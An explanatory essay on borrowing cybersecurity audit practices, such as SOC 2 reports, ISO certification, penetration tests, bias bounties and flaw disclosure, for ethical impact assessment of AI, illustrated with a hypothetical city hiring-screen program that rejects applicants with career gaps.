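# Ethical impact assessment of AI on the model of cybersecurity audits

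## What are an ethical impact assessment and a cybersecurity audit?

An ethical impact assessment of an AI product is a structured inquiry into whom the product may harm or benefit, how much, and what its makers or buyers will do about it. A cybersecurity audit examines a computer system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated security criteria and reports a finding. Impact assessment began with American environmental law around 1970 and spread to privacy and human rights. Auditing comes from accountancy, and accountants still sign many of the reports that companies use to reassure customers that their data are safe.

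Several researchers, standards bodies and practitioners now propose to assess the ethical impact of AI with the methods of cybersecurity audits. A company would list beforehand how its product could do harm, test the product as an attacker would, compare its safeguards with a standard, have an outsider certify the result, and keep a plan ready for failures. The proposal is appealing because AI ethics has had many principles but few procedures. Ayling and Chapman's *Putting AI ethics to work* gathered 169 documents on AI ethics from 2016 to 2020, and only 39 of them gave organisations a practical tool.

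A city government that receives far more job applications than its staff can read might buy a screening program from a software company. The program scores each application and rejects everyone below a cut-off. A security auditor would check whether a thief could copy the applicants' files, while someone assessing the ethics would examine who gets rejected and why.

### The assessment, step by step

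The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reduces impact assessment to one question about any AI system: "for whom could it fail?" The scrutiny needed depends on the stakes, which the think tank considers much higher for hiring decisions than for film recommendations.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) turns that question into a long form. The UN agency wrote it to put into practice the recommendation on AI ethics that its 193 member states adopted in 2021. The form is mainly for public officials who buy AI systems, though a company can use it on its own product. The assessment starts before the purchase, while the buyer can still decide against using AI. It continues during the tender, when the buyer can send some of the questions to bidders and weigh their replies. Once the system is running, the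 team returns to the form at regular intervals.

The first half sets the scope. The city's team describes the program and its purpose, notes whether applicants can challenge or opt out of its output, and lists what it depends on, such as a ready-made language model from another supplier. The team then has to justify using AI at all and say whether anyone considered a simpler algorithm or a method without one. Social scoring and mass surveillance are prohibited. The team also names the person with the final say and plans how to consult the people affected. Here UNESCO asks who has the least power to influence the tool, which for a hiring screen is surely the applicant.

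The second half has seven chapters: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness. Each opens with questions about safeguards. Under fairness, for instance, the team reports whether anyone has tested the algorithm on different groups, whether its accuracy differed between them, and which technical definition of fairness the designers had in mind. Then come tables for possible benefits and possible harms. Suppose the team suspects that the program marks down people with gaps in their employment, and so rejects those who left work to care for a relative. Its entry might look like this:

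| What the team rates | UNESCO's levels | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (gravity) | Moderate or minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Serious |
| Scope | Who (primary, secondary, unexpected) and for how long (short-term to intergenerational) | Applicants returning from care, and their families; medium-term |
| Remediability | High, medium, low, very low | Low, since UNESCO counts economic loss among the harms that are hard to undo |
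| Likelihood | Low, medium, high, very high | High, if the program learned from past hiring decisions |

Next to these ratings, the team records how much existing safeguards reduce the harm, which safeguards it will add, what would make it switch the system off immediately, and how long redress would take.

UNESCO provides no formula for combining the ratings into a verdict and sets no pass mark. It concedes that severity depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams", which is why it wants written reasons beside each score. Two conscientious teams could rate the same program differently and both complete the form correctly. The result is a file of answers, ratings and promises, which UNESCO encourages but does not require governments to publish. Nobody outside the project has to check it. The form includes questions about whether the system is audited, who audits it and whether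 the auditor has a conflict of interest, but a team can answer "no audit" and still proceed.

### The audit, step by step

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit, in the broadest sense, as an independent examination of any entity that leads to an opinion about it. The auditor compares the entity's past or present conduct with predefined standards, regulations or norms. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the audited company nor its customers.

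A common product of this kind in cybersecurity is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which is based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The Journal of Accountancy explained in 2011 that one purpose of the report is to help organisations oversee the outside firms they hand tasks to. Our city could reasonably ask its software supplier for a SOC 2 report.

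METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) shows how such a report works. METR is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI models, but here it is the organisation being audited.

The report first defines its scope, which is the platform on which METR runs its tests of AI models. It leaves out the developers' experimental environments and the actual controls at Amazon, whose data centres host the platform. It then sets out general criteria and the controls, which are specific measures meant to lower a risk. For example, one criterion calls for "a commitment to integrity and ethical values", and beside it METR lists background checks on new employees, a code of conduct that they must acknowledge, confidentiality agreements and yearly performance reviews. These controls address ethics in a sense, but they concern the conduct of staff rather than a product's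 effects on outsiders. METR selected security from the five available categories (the others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) and wrote its own controls. The auditor had to judge whether those controls suited the criteria.

In December 2025 the auditor, a Florida firm named Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls in place on 1 August 2025 were suitably designed to provide "reasonable assurance" that METR would keep its security commitments, if the controls operated effectively and Amazon did its part. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies, and "reasonable assurance" is less than certainty. The auditor warned that people can make mistakes or get around controls, and that controls may become unsuitable as conditions change.

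METR's report is a Type 1, so it covers the design of controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it adds a description of the auditor's tests and their results. Auditors can use sampling for these tests. METR, for example, requires new staff to complete security training within thirty days. To check whether such a rule was followed over a year, an auditor could pick twenty-five names from the list of everyone hired and ask for each person's dated training record. If three records are late or missing, the auditor has found a deviation. KPMG, one of the large audit firms, lists flagging deviations among the purposes of a SOC 2 examination. Management then has to find out why the three records were late or missing and change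 the procedure, and the next audit can test the new one.

The length of the period a Type 2 report covers matters more than the "Type 2" label. QuesTek Innovations' (2025) report covers three months, while Mango Practice's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2026) covers a full year. If a control runs once a quarter, the auditor can examine one instance of it over three months and four over a year.

SOC 2 reports also have a restricted readership. METR's report is meant for management, customers, business partners, regulators and others who know enough about the system to read it properly, although METR has posted it online. A job applicant would not normally be on such a list, because the software company's customer is the city.

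### Certificates and penetration tests

Two other products are loosely called security audits, and a buyer who confuses them with SOC 2 will misunderstand what they prove.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, which organisations use to find their security risks, decide what to do about them and keep checking. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2022) contains requirements for setting up, running and continually improving such a system, and an organisation that claims conformity must meet every requirement in the main clauses. The standard also has an annex of specific controls, but ISO27001security's *Topic-specific policies* explains that a certified organisation uses the annex to check that it has forgotten nothing, and can choose other measures. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation has met a standard.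 NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, a page from one such body, describes a three-year cycle of annual audits, the last of which is for recertification. Certification therefore covers how an organisation manages risk, but does not show how well any single product resists attack.

A penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, comes closer to that. The American standards institute NIST has a guide to security testing by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), and Vumetric, a company that sells penetration tests, summarises its procedure as four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The testers agree with the owner on what they may test, look for openings, try to get in, and write up what they found. A successful break-in is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one proves less, since the next attacker may have more time or a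 better idea. The test can also be part of a larger audit. METR, for example, lists regular penetration tests among its security commitments, alongside encryption and access rules.

### Where the two procedures part, and how they can meet

An ethical impact assessment is used to anticipate what might happen and to whom, while a cybersecurity audit checks evidence against existing criteria.

People do not use "assessment" and "audit" consistently. Ayling and Chapman found that much of the AI ethics literature uses the two terms interchangeably. In their own study, they used "assessment" for work done before the fact and "audit" for work done after it. The Bipartisan Policy Center distinguishes them mainly by who does the work, and calls an examination an audit when the organisation brings in a third party. Neither distinction always holds, because UNESCO's teams return to their assessment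 after the system is in use, and many companies employ their own auditors. The presence of criteria is probably a more useful test, because it explains what each procedure misses.

An auditor who keeps to the criteria will not report a harm the criteria don't cover. The company behind the screening program could earn a clean SOC 2 report, with every application encrypted and every login on record, while the program turns away everyone who spent two years caring for a parent. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a power station that produces electricity without interruption while polluting. By contrast, a team doing an ethical impact assessment can foresee the rejected carers and write down that a person will review every rejection, but nothing in the form establishes that the reviews take place.

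Raji and her co-authors, most of them then at Google, designed a procedure that combines an impact assessment, which identifies possible harms, with an audit, which tests for them and documents the results. The company's own staff carry out this internal audit in five stages before the product's release. In the first, scoping, the auditors write a social impact assessment and an ethical review of the intended use, with outside experts and marginalised groups among the reviewers. In the second, mapping, they record who is building what, interview the engineers and begin a list of possible failures and their consequences. In the third, they collect documents, including those on where the training data came from and how the model performs for different groups. In the fourth, testing, they give the product inputs chosen to make it fail and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, they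 compare the results with the company's declared AI principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a summary report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical clients. One wants a photo booth whose camera fires when the customer smiles. The auditors notice that this seemingly harmless feature will fail some autistic people and people from cultures with different smiling habits. Suggested fixes include more varied training data and keeping the feature off unless the customer turns it on. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death. That audit may end with the project paused or cancelled. These examples show how the procedure would run, but they are not evidence that it has worked on a real product.

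It also has two weaknesses, which its designers acknowledge. The auditors share an employer with the people they audit, and the criteria are vague. An engineer cannot tell from a principle such as "fairness" how close the results for two groups must be, or whether a screening program that lets through 40% of men and 34% of women has failed. A SOC 2 auditor at least starts from published criteria that somebody else wrote.

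Most of the tools that Ayling and Chapman examined were weaker than this in one respect or the other. They classed 16 of the 39 tools as impact assessments and 16 as audits, and compared them with older practice in fields such as environmental protection and finance. All 16 assessments relied on a checklist or questionnaire, as did four of the audits. Only five of the assessments had a process for public participation, which environmental law often makes compulsory. Only five of the 39 tools provided for any outside checking, even counting incident databases, which make failures public but do not certify anything. UNESCO's later form does better on participation but has the same gap in outside checking.

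### Three kinds of evidence

Whether any of this helps the applicant is a separate matter, and three sorts of evidence bear on it.

Output evidence shows that someone produced a document, such as when the city completes UNESCO's form and posts it on its website. Change evidence shows that a decision or product changed as a result. For example, the software company stops the program from counting gaps in employment, or the city has a person read every rejected application. Outcome evidence shows that harm fell, in this case that fewer capable people miss out on a job because they once cared for a relative.

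Each can exist without the next. The city may publish its form and still buy the program unchanged. The company may remove the employment gap from the score and find that the program gets the same information from the applicant's age and dates of study, so the same people still lose out.

Outcome evidence is the hardest to get, but for hiring, social scientists have a method confusingly called an audit study. Mökander recalls the best-known one, from 2004. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. Testers could send the city matched applications, with and without a two-year gap, before and after the repair. If the difference in rejections shrinks at the city but not at a similar employer that repaired nothing, the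 applicants are probably better off.

That requires a measurement made before the repair, which designers of AI ethics tools have seldom asked for. Of the 16 impact assessments in Ayling and Chapman's collection, one included a study of baseline conditions and none included a way to measure change.

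## Which security methods have been adapted to find ethical harms?

Suppose the city measures its screening program's results before anyone repairs it. In one month, 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply (men and women, say). The program advances 180 people from group A, which is 30%, and 84 from group B, which is 21%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70.

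Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American employment regulators use for this ratio, a value below 0.80 is a sign that a selection method may discriminate and a reason to look further. The city's program would have needed to advance 12 more people from group B, for a total of 96, to reach 0.80, and 36 more to reach equal rates.

The city can't tell from the ratio why group B does worse. Imagine that the full picture, which nobody has yet put together, looks like this:

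| Applicants who advance | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) |
| No gap in employment | 180 of 540 (33%) | 84 of 252 (33%) |
| Gap in employment | 0 of 60 | 0 of 148 |

The program rejects all 208 people with an employment gap and advances a third of everyone else in each group. Group B does worse only because more of its members took time off, mostly to care for a relative. The city could reach 0.80 by advancing twelve more people from group B who never took a break, but the program would still reject everyone who took time off to care for a relative. A borrowed security method is useful to the city if it would lead someone to count applicants by employment gap.

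### Attacking a design's good intentions

Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good*, proposed "ethics pen-testing" for AI projects that claim to benefit society. Berendt, a computer scientist, took over the attitude of a penetration test more than its tools. Security specialists know that no system is completely secure, so they treat a successful attack as useful information. Berendt wants AI designers to accept the same treatment of their good intentions. The attackers should be people other than the developers, including representatives of the groups the system will affect, and they work through four questions:

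- What is the problem?
- Who defines it?
- What is the role of knowledge?
- What are the important side effects and dynamics?

Berendt applies the questions to drug policy. The "drug problem" could be that people use drugs, that they sell them, that users commit crimes or die early, or that there aren't enough drugs. Each definition leads to a different system. If the problem is dealing, the police may want software that predicts where to patrol. Researchers in Scotland who took early death as the problem used data to show how often people died of overdoses shortly after leaving prison. The response was to hand out emergency kits with an antidote, and deaths fell. Berendt also uses this example for the question about knowledge, because drug users already know that drugs are bad for them and another warning would have done little. The example for side effects is patrol software that learns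 from past arrests. It sends officers back to the same streets, where they make more arrests, and the software then learns from those arrests too.

In the city's case, the personnel department would probably define the problem as too many applications. A tester who speaks for carers could reply that the city is short of reliable staff and is rejecting 208 applications without reading them. On knowledge, the testers might point out that the score predicts whom managers used to hire, which is different from predicting who would do the job well.

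The question about side effects exposes the most serious weakness in the impact ratio. Carers may hear that applying is a waste of time and stop. If all 148 in group B did so, 84 of the remaining 252 would advance, or 33%, against 30% in group A. Group B would then have the highest selection rate. The ratio would be 0.90, so the city would pass the four-fifths rule without hiring any more carers.

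An ethics pen-test produces a list of weaknesses for the designers to work on. There is no pass mark, and Berendt expects testers and designers to disagree sometimes about whether anything is broken. To find out whether researchers already ask such questions, Berendt read 99 contributions to four conferences on AI or data science "for good". Nearly all had one social goal and one computational goal, with no discussion of alternatives. Only one described several groups of stakeholders helping to formulate the technical problem, and only one considered how its analysis and the resulting policy might affect each other over time. Many contributions were short abstracts or slides, so the researchers may have considered more than they wrote down. The survey is a reason to try ethics pen-testing, but it doesn't show whether the method works.

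### A development cycle borrowed from security

Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, ties each kind of scrutiny to a stage of building the product, whereas Berendt's questions can be asked about a project at any time. Galinkin, who worked for the security company Rapid7, started from how companies handled software security. Proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended often took more work than writing it, so most companies settled for routine steps that made serious bugs less likely and a plan to deal with the rest.

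Galinkin thinks AI ethics is in a similar position. Mathematical definitions of fairness can be very hard to compute and rarely cover all the harm a system does. Explanations of a model's output can also mislead, because people trust the output more when it comes with an explanation, even a wrong one. The proposed cycle has five steps, which a company adds to its usual development process.

**Planning and review** comes before anyone writes code. The team reads the findings from earlier systems and decides what it would do if it had to switch the new one off. The city's team might come across complaints about an older screening tool. It would also have to decide who would read 1,000 applications a month if the program were out of service, and it may well find that nobody has the time.

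**Design review**, in security, means examining a system's architecture and operations to decide where it needs protections such as encryption, login checks and logging. In the ethical version, reviewers follow the data from its source to what happens after a prediction. Galinkin's questions include whether any input could cause trouble, whether someone could use the logs to trace a reported problem, and which actions follow automatically. The city's reviewers would trace the path from the application form to the rejection e-mail. Beyond what the ratio of 0.70 shows, they might discover that the program calculates "months since last job" from the dates on a CV, although the form never asks about gaps, and that no person sees an application below the cut-off.

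**Harm modelling** is Galinkin's adaptation of threat modelling, in which a security team lists before release the ways someone could attack a system and chooses a countermeasure for each. Harm modelling covers harm that malicious users could do to other people through the system, such as an outsider getting the city's program to reveal details of past applicants whose files it learned from. It also covers harm the system does when everyone behaves properly. Galinkin's example is a malware detector that learns to associate the Chinese language with danger and then keeps Chinese speakers from legitimate websites.

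For the city, this second list should include carers and other people with gaps in their employment, such as those who have been ill or in prison. The countermeasure could be to send their applications to a member of staff. Galinkin recommends putting such measures in place before launch, when they protect the first users and don't require anyone to take the system offline. However, Galinkin would invite people from throughout the organisation to this exercise, whereas Berendt would also invite a carer, who is more likely to bring up employment gaps than a software engineer with an unbroken career.

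Galinkin places design review before harm modelling because it is difficult to list the threats to a system before it has been designed. Some security teams reverse the order so that reviewers already know which threats to look for, and Galinkin accepts either approach.

**Penetration testing** takes place when the product is ready or already running. Testers use an attacker's techniques to look for harm as well as security holes. They test the full system, not just the model, because a later processing step may correct a bias or make it worse. At the city, testers could borrow the method of an audit study and send matched applications that differ only in a two-year career gap. If they sent 90 pairs, and 30 of the applications without a gap advanced but none of those with one did, they would know that the gap itself causes the rejection. The impact ratio can't isolate the gap's effect in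 this way because it compares two groups of people who may differ in many ways.

This work requires knowledge of both security and society, and few organisations had even the security knowledge when Galinkin wrote. In a survey Galinkin cites, only 3 of 28 organisations tested the security of their machine-learning systems.

**Incident response** starts when a harm becomes known, perhaps through a complaint or news report. In security, the team shuts the intruder out, repairs the weakness that let them in and makes sure they can't return, while a continuity plan keeps the business going. Galinkin's version begins by identifying the harm, and then has three parts.

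The first part is the continuity plan, which depends on how serious the harm is. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the company may have to suspend the whole fleet, whereas a program that crops photographs badly can stay in use. The city could keep using its program to sort applications but stop it from rejecting anyone.

The next step is to find the root cause. Galinkin would look first at what has changed since the system last worked acceptably. After a recent update, the team checks whether the previous version would have caused the same harm. If it would not have, the team removes or alters components one at a time to see which change makes the harm go away. The city's supplier could switch off the calculation of employment gaps and score the 1,000 applications again. If about a third of each group now advances, some 200 people from group A and 133 from group B, the impact ratio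 is practically 1 and the supplier has found the cause. It should still ask why the program had learned to penalise gaps. If managers used to do so, the program may learn to do the same from other data.

The last part is the remedy, which has to address both the cause and the people harmed. Galinkin considers the cause easier to fix. The cycle doesn't settle who owes what to the victims of an algorithm, which is still an open question. The city could reopen all 208 applications, including the 60 from group A that a comparison between groups tends to hide, but it may already have filled the jobs.

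The team then writes up what it learned and returns to planning. Each round should be quicker than the last, and a round can end with a decision not to use AI. Galinkin presents the cycle as a proposal and openly assumes that companies want to find harms, can recognise and repair them, and have the necessary skills, though most lack these skills.

### Risk matrices and layers of safeguards

Harm modelling can leave a team with a long list of harms in no order of priority. Security teams often rank their risks with a matrix of likelihood against size of loss, where each cell gives a level of risk from very low to very high. An ethical version adds a third dimension for how far a countermeasure would infringe an ethical principle. This is useful when the countermeasure itself does some harm.

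For example, the city might add an online test and suspect that some applicants get a friend to take it for them. Cheating is very likely and the loss would be moderate, so the team rates the risk as high. One option is to leave the test as it is, which doesn't infringe on privacy. Another is to scan applicants' faces, which is a significant infringement. A third is to also record how they type and move the mouse, which is a very significant one. If the face scan alone would lower the risk to moderate, someone has to decide whether that reduction is worth the loss of privacy. A second grid combines the level of infringement with the strength of possible protections, such as deleting the scans promptly, to give the remaining level of infringement.

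People who know the system have to choose every level in the grids without measurement, so two teams could choose differently, as they could with UNESCO's ratings. The grids give the city a written trade-off that an official can defend or reject. The impact ratio does not help with this decision, because the program could select both groups equally and still film all of them.

The more recent *Security-informed AI Ethics Framework*, a practitioner's four-week project, turns seven security concepts into ethical controls. Nobody has yet tried it on a live system, and its one worked case applies it retrospectively to a health-care algorithm. Several of the controls overlap with Galinkin's steps, but two add to them.

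One adapted method is defence in depth, which puts several barriers in an attacker's way in case one fails. The ethical barriers are checks on the training data, fairness measures in the algorithm, monitoring of the output, and human review with a route for complaints. If the city's supplier overlooked the employment gap in the data, someone monitoring the reasons for rejection might still notice it, and if not, an applicant could complain.

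The other method is the principle of least privilege, under which a computer account gets only the access it needs. The framework reverses this into "minimum opacity", meaning that a system should hide only what it must to prevent misuse. A rejected applicant would learn that a gap lowered their score, but perhaps not the exact weights, which would help others game the program.

The framework also has a worksheet, with questions such as "What seemingly neutral variables might correlate with protected characteristics?" Anyone who answered this carefully for the city would probably identify employment gaps. The framework's scoring system is less helpful. A company counts how many of the listed controls it has and receives a maturity level, from "basic" to "optimizing". Because this is output evidence, the company could reach the top level while the program went on rejecting carers. The project's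 stated limitations include the lack of measures of success.

### Paying outsiders to find bias

In all the methods so far, the company or its client chooses the testers. With a bug bounty, a software company invites anyone to look for security flaws and pays those who find them, usually paying more for more serious flaws. Finders don't disclose a flaw until the company has had time to fix it.

In the summer of 2021, Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. It covered the program that cropped photographs by predicting which part people would look at first. Users had complained in 2020 that the program treated people of different races unequally, and Twitter's own analysis had confirmed that it did not treat everyone fairly. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team led the competition, according to Tech Brew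 (2021).

Entrants in Twitter's competition received the model and the cropping code, and had from 30 July to 6 August to show a harm that Twitter had missed. Four judges helped review the entries. Twitter ran the competition separately from its security bounty, and would close any bias report sent to the security bounty as "Not Applicable".

*Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes scoring as the hardest part of Twitter's challenge to design. A security team can rank a flaw by what an attacker could do with it, but Twitter needed a scheme specific enough to compare entries and open enough to include harms nobody had thought of. The company assigned different numbers of points to different types of harm, paid particular attention to demeaning or stereotyped portrayals, and had entrants argue in words why their findings mattered.

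Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the bounty drew more than 30 entries, including one from a school student, and that five shared $7,000. The winner altered faces step by step to see how the cropping program responded, and found that it favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Others found that it seldom picked out people with white hair in a group photograph and favoured English over Arabic script in memes. One entrant showed that a simple border around a picture would prevent the cropping.

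For the hiring program, the supplier could publish the scoring model with a few thousand invented applications, since real ones would expose applicants' private information. Entrants could then change one detail at a time, as Twitter's winner did. A former soldier might try military job titles, and someone who studied abroad might try a foreign university. The city can calculate an impact ratio only for groups it has decided to compare, and it would not have thought of all these groups.

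Twitter's bounty produced findings quickly. A member of the ethics team said at the award ceremony that "it would have taken us a year" to identify all these biases. Twitter had begun to show photographs uncropped in May 2021, before the competition, so the bounty did not cause that change. The company promised to use the scoring scheme in its internal risk assessments, but there is no evidence that this or any other change followed.

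Kayser-Bril also doubts that bias bounties can become what security bounties are now. The prize money was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and some 25 entrants got nothing. Finding a security flaw, by comparison, paid more than $10,000 on average. Twitter had also opened a relatively unimportant program, which outsiders could already have tested by posting pictures from a dummy account.

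### Reporting a flaw after someone finds it

People discover harms all year, including outside the week of a competition. Cybersecurity handles such discoveries through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the public learns of the problem after the maker has had time to fix it. A shared catalogue gives each vulnerability a number, and related systems identify the affected products and score the severity, so companies can check whether they use an affected product. American civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy.

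This routine would not help the city's carers, because the catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A program that rejects every carer may still keep its data secret, unaltered and available. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed a parallel routine for "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the designers' stated intent and scope.

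They see several reasons why a flaw is harder to establish than a vulnerability. Everyone expects a machine-learning model to make mistakes, so a single one proves little. A carer may report a rejection, but the city's program also turned down 528 people with no gap. The report becomes useful when it shows a pattern, but people can then dispute the statistics. A company may dismiss a valid report by saying the model is within its normal error rate, and a reporter may present a misleading sample. If the company updates the model in the meantime, nobody can reproduce the problem.

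Cattell and colleagues suggest four remedies. The maker would publish an extended model card, a document stating what the model is and is not for. Another process would add common uses that the maker did not foresee. An automated process would check whether a reported flaw can be reproduced, and an independent panel would rule on disputes. A carers' charity could send the supplier its 90 pairs of applications, have the result verified and, if the supplier rejected the report, appeal to the panel.

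However, the supplier writes the card, so it can get around this by choosing how to describe the program. The rejection of all carers looks like a flaw if the supplier writes that the program "ranks applicants by relevant skills". If the supplier instead writes that it "prefers recent, continuous experience", the same rejections are intended behaviour, and the charity would have to object to the intention.

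If the supplier built its hiring program on another company's language model, other hiring programs built on that model may have the same flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that distribute reports by tag. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of one of its models.

By 2026 this was still mostly a plan. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. They found that:

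- only three let reporters remain anonymous;
- the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and used different categories of harm;
- there was little evidence that developers made reports public or shared them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.

Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed. The study concludes that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its counterpart in software security.

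Its remedy is a common form, designed with feedback from 49 experts. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Such material can be illegal even to possess, so it goes to the authorities instead. Six fields are compulsory. The reporter can then send the finished report to many developers, agencies and databases at once. Security researchers tried out early versions with real flaws they had found, and the designers changed the form in response. Future research would need to establish whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

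A rejected applicant has fewer ways to report a problem than a researcher who finds a flaw in a chatbot. Each of the four developer channels in the comparison accepts reports only about that developer's own systems. The AI Incident Database accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about any system, but an entry there would only record the case and would not oblige the city or the supplier to act.

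Some professional testers have written their own disclosure rules. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A security vulnerability is something that is widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious people can exploit, and that a specific technical fix can repair. Transluce gives developers advance notice of these vulnerabilities, as is customary in security. It classes most of its findings as behavioural flaws. The treatment of carers would surely be one, because people may disagree about whether an employer is entitled to prefer continuous experience. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum now requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy.

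### Protection for the people who test

Whoever sends those 90 pairs of invented applications may break the website's terms of use. Security researchers faced lawsuits and threats for similar work. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers under the main American law against hacking.

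In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that AI testers needed broader protection. They examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that existing promises to protect testers mostly covered traditional security problems, such as break-ins to accounts. Someone who got a model to produce hate speech in order to report it could lose their account. Researchers had already lost accounts at several companies, and one artist was suspended repeatedly after investigating whether the image generator Midjourney copied existing works.

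The proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue testers who follow its disclosure rules, which usually include keeping a flaw confidential for about 90 days. The company must not be the sole judge of whether testers acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend testers' accounts, or at least to reinstate them after a transparent appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that companies don't admit only friendly ones. These promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges, which the state brings. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, which is rare evidence in this field of a proposal changing a company's practice.

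In January 2026 HackerOne, which had hosted Twitter's competition, introduced a voluntary safe harbour specifically for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them over authorised work. Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that HackerOne acted partly because the Justice Department's policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

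Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten American state bills on the most advanced AI models, four of which had become law by August. None directly restricts security researchers, but none gives a safe harbour to those who use such a model in authorised testing. Disclose.io infers that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will give developers another reason to refuse requests that merely resemble attacks. Connecticut's law comes closest to solving this problem because it counts access as a cyberattack only if it is unauthorised or goes beyond what the owner permitted.

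These bills concern the developers of large models, so they would hardly affect a firm that sells hiring software. The carers' charity would have to rely on promises from both the supplier and the city. The supplier can agree not to sue over tests of its program, but only the city can authorise the applications, because they arrive through its website.

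## How would an ethics audit be certified and its result stated?

The carers' charity can show that the hiring program penalises career gaps, but the city official who signs the contract would probably prefer a certificate. Suppliers already know how to get certified for security, and standards bodies have copied the security arrangement for AI almost heading by heading.

### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation develops, sells or uses AI. ISO's management standards share a common structure, so the main clauses have the same headings as those of ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, gets its senior managers to commit to a policy, assesses its risks, assigns competent staff, carries out its plans,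 checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Like ISO/IEC 27001, the standard has an annex of controls, in this case 38, and the organisation has to explain in writing which ones it uses and which it leaves out. The certificate follows the same three-year cycle of yearly audits.

The main addition in 42001 is an impact assessment. A company that follows 27001 mainly considers what could happen to its information. Under 42001, it must also consider how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society, record its findings and take them into account when it assesses its risks.

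ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems. It covers when to carry out and repeat the assessment, who should take part, and what to record about the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects, and its likely benefits and harms. It has much in common with UNESCO's form. Because it consists of recommendations, a company can't be certified for following it.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds rules about AI, including what auditors must know about the technology, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 27006 does the same for information security. A national accreditation body can then check the certifiers, so the city would have two layers of outside scrutiny. Most of the tools that Ayling and Chapman collected had no outside scrutiny.

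Neither layer would show the city whether the program treats carers well. Suppose the supplier's policy requires it to calculate impact ratios for men and women every quarter and refer anything below 0.80 to a committee. The city's ratio is 0.70, so the supplier refers it. The committee discusses it, notes that customers want recent experience, leaves the program as it is and sets a date to look again. The certifier's auditor later finds the calculation, the minutes and the signatures in order. A good auditor might object that the impact assessment never considered employment gaps, but 42001 has no minimum selection rate and no list of groups that a hiring program must treat alike.

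A certificate's scope can also mislead a buyer. For example, it might cover the supplier's main office but not the screening product the supplier acquired last year.

### Attempts at a SOC 2 for AI

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), comes closer to assessing the product itself. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures such agents, launched it in 2025 and markets it as a SOC 2 for agents. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An outside auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers also try to make the agent fail, for instance by getting it to leak data. At launch, the society heading covered only catastrophic misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons.

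The sponsor wants customers to pass, but it also pays out if an insured agent causes a loss, so it has good reason to find out which agents are dangerous. That incentive does little for carers, because an applicant who never learns why the program rejected them won't file a claim, and the sponsor loses nothing.

Other sponsors have extended their existing security certificates to cover AI. HITRUST, a company best known for certifying the protection of health data, certifies the security of AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has added AI to its public register of cloud companies' security assessments. Both programs were set up to check security, which is very different from checking whether an AI system treats applicants fairly.

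### How hard did the auditor look?

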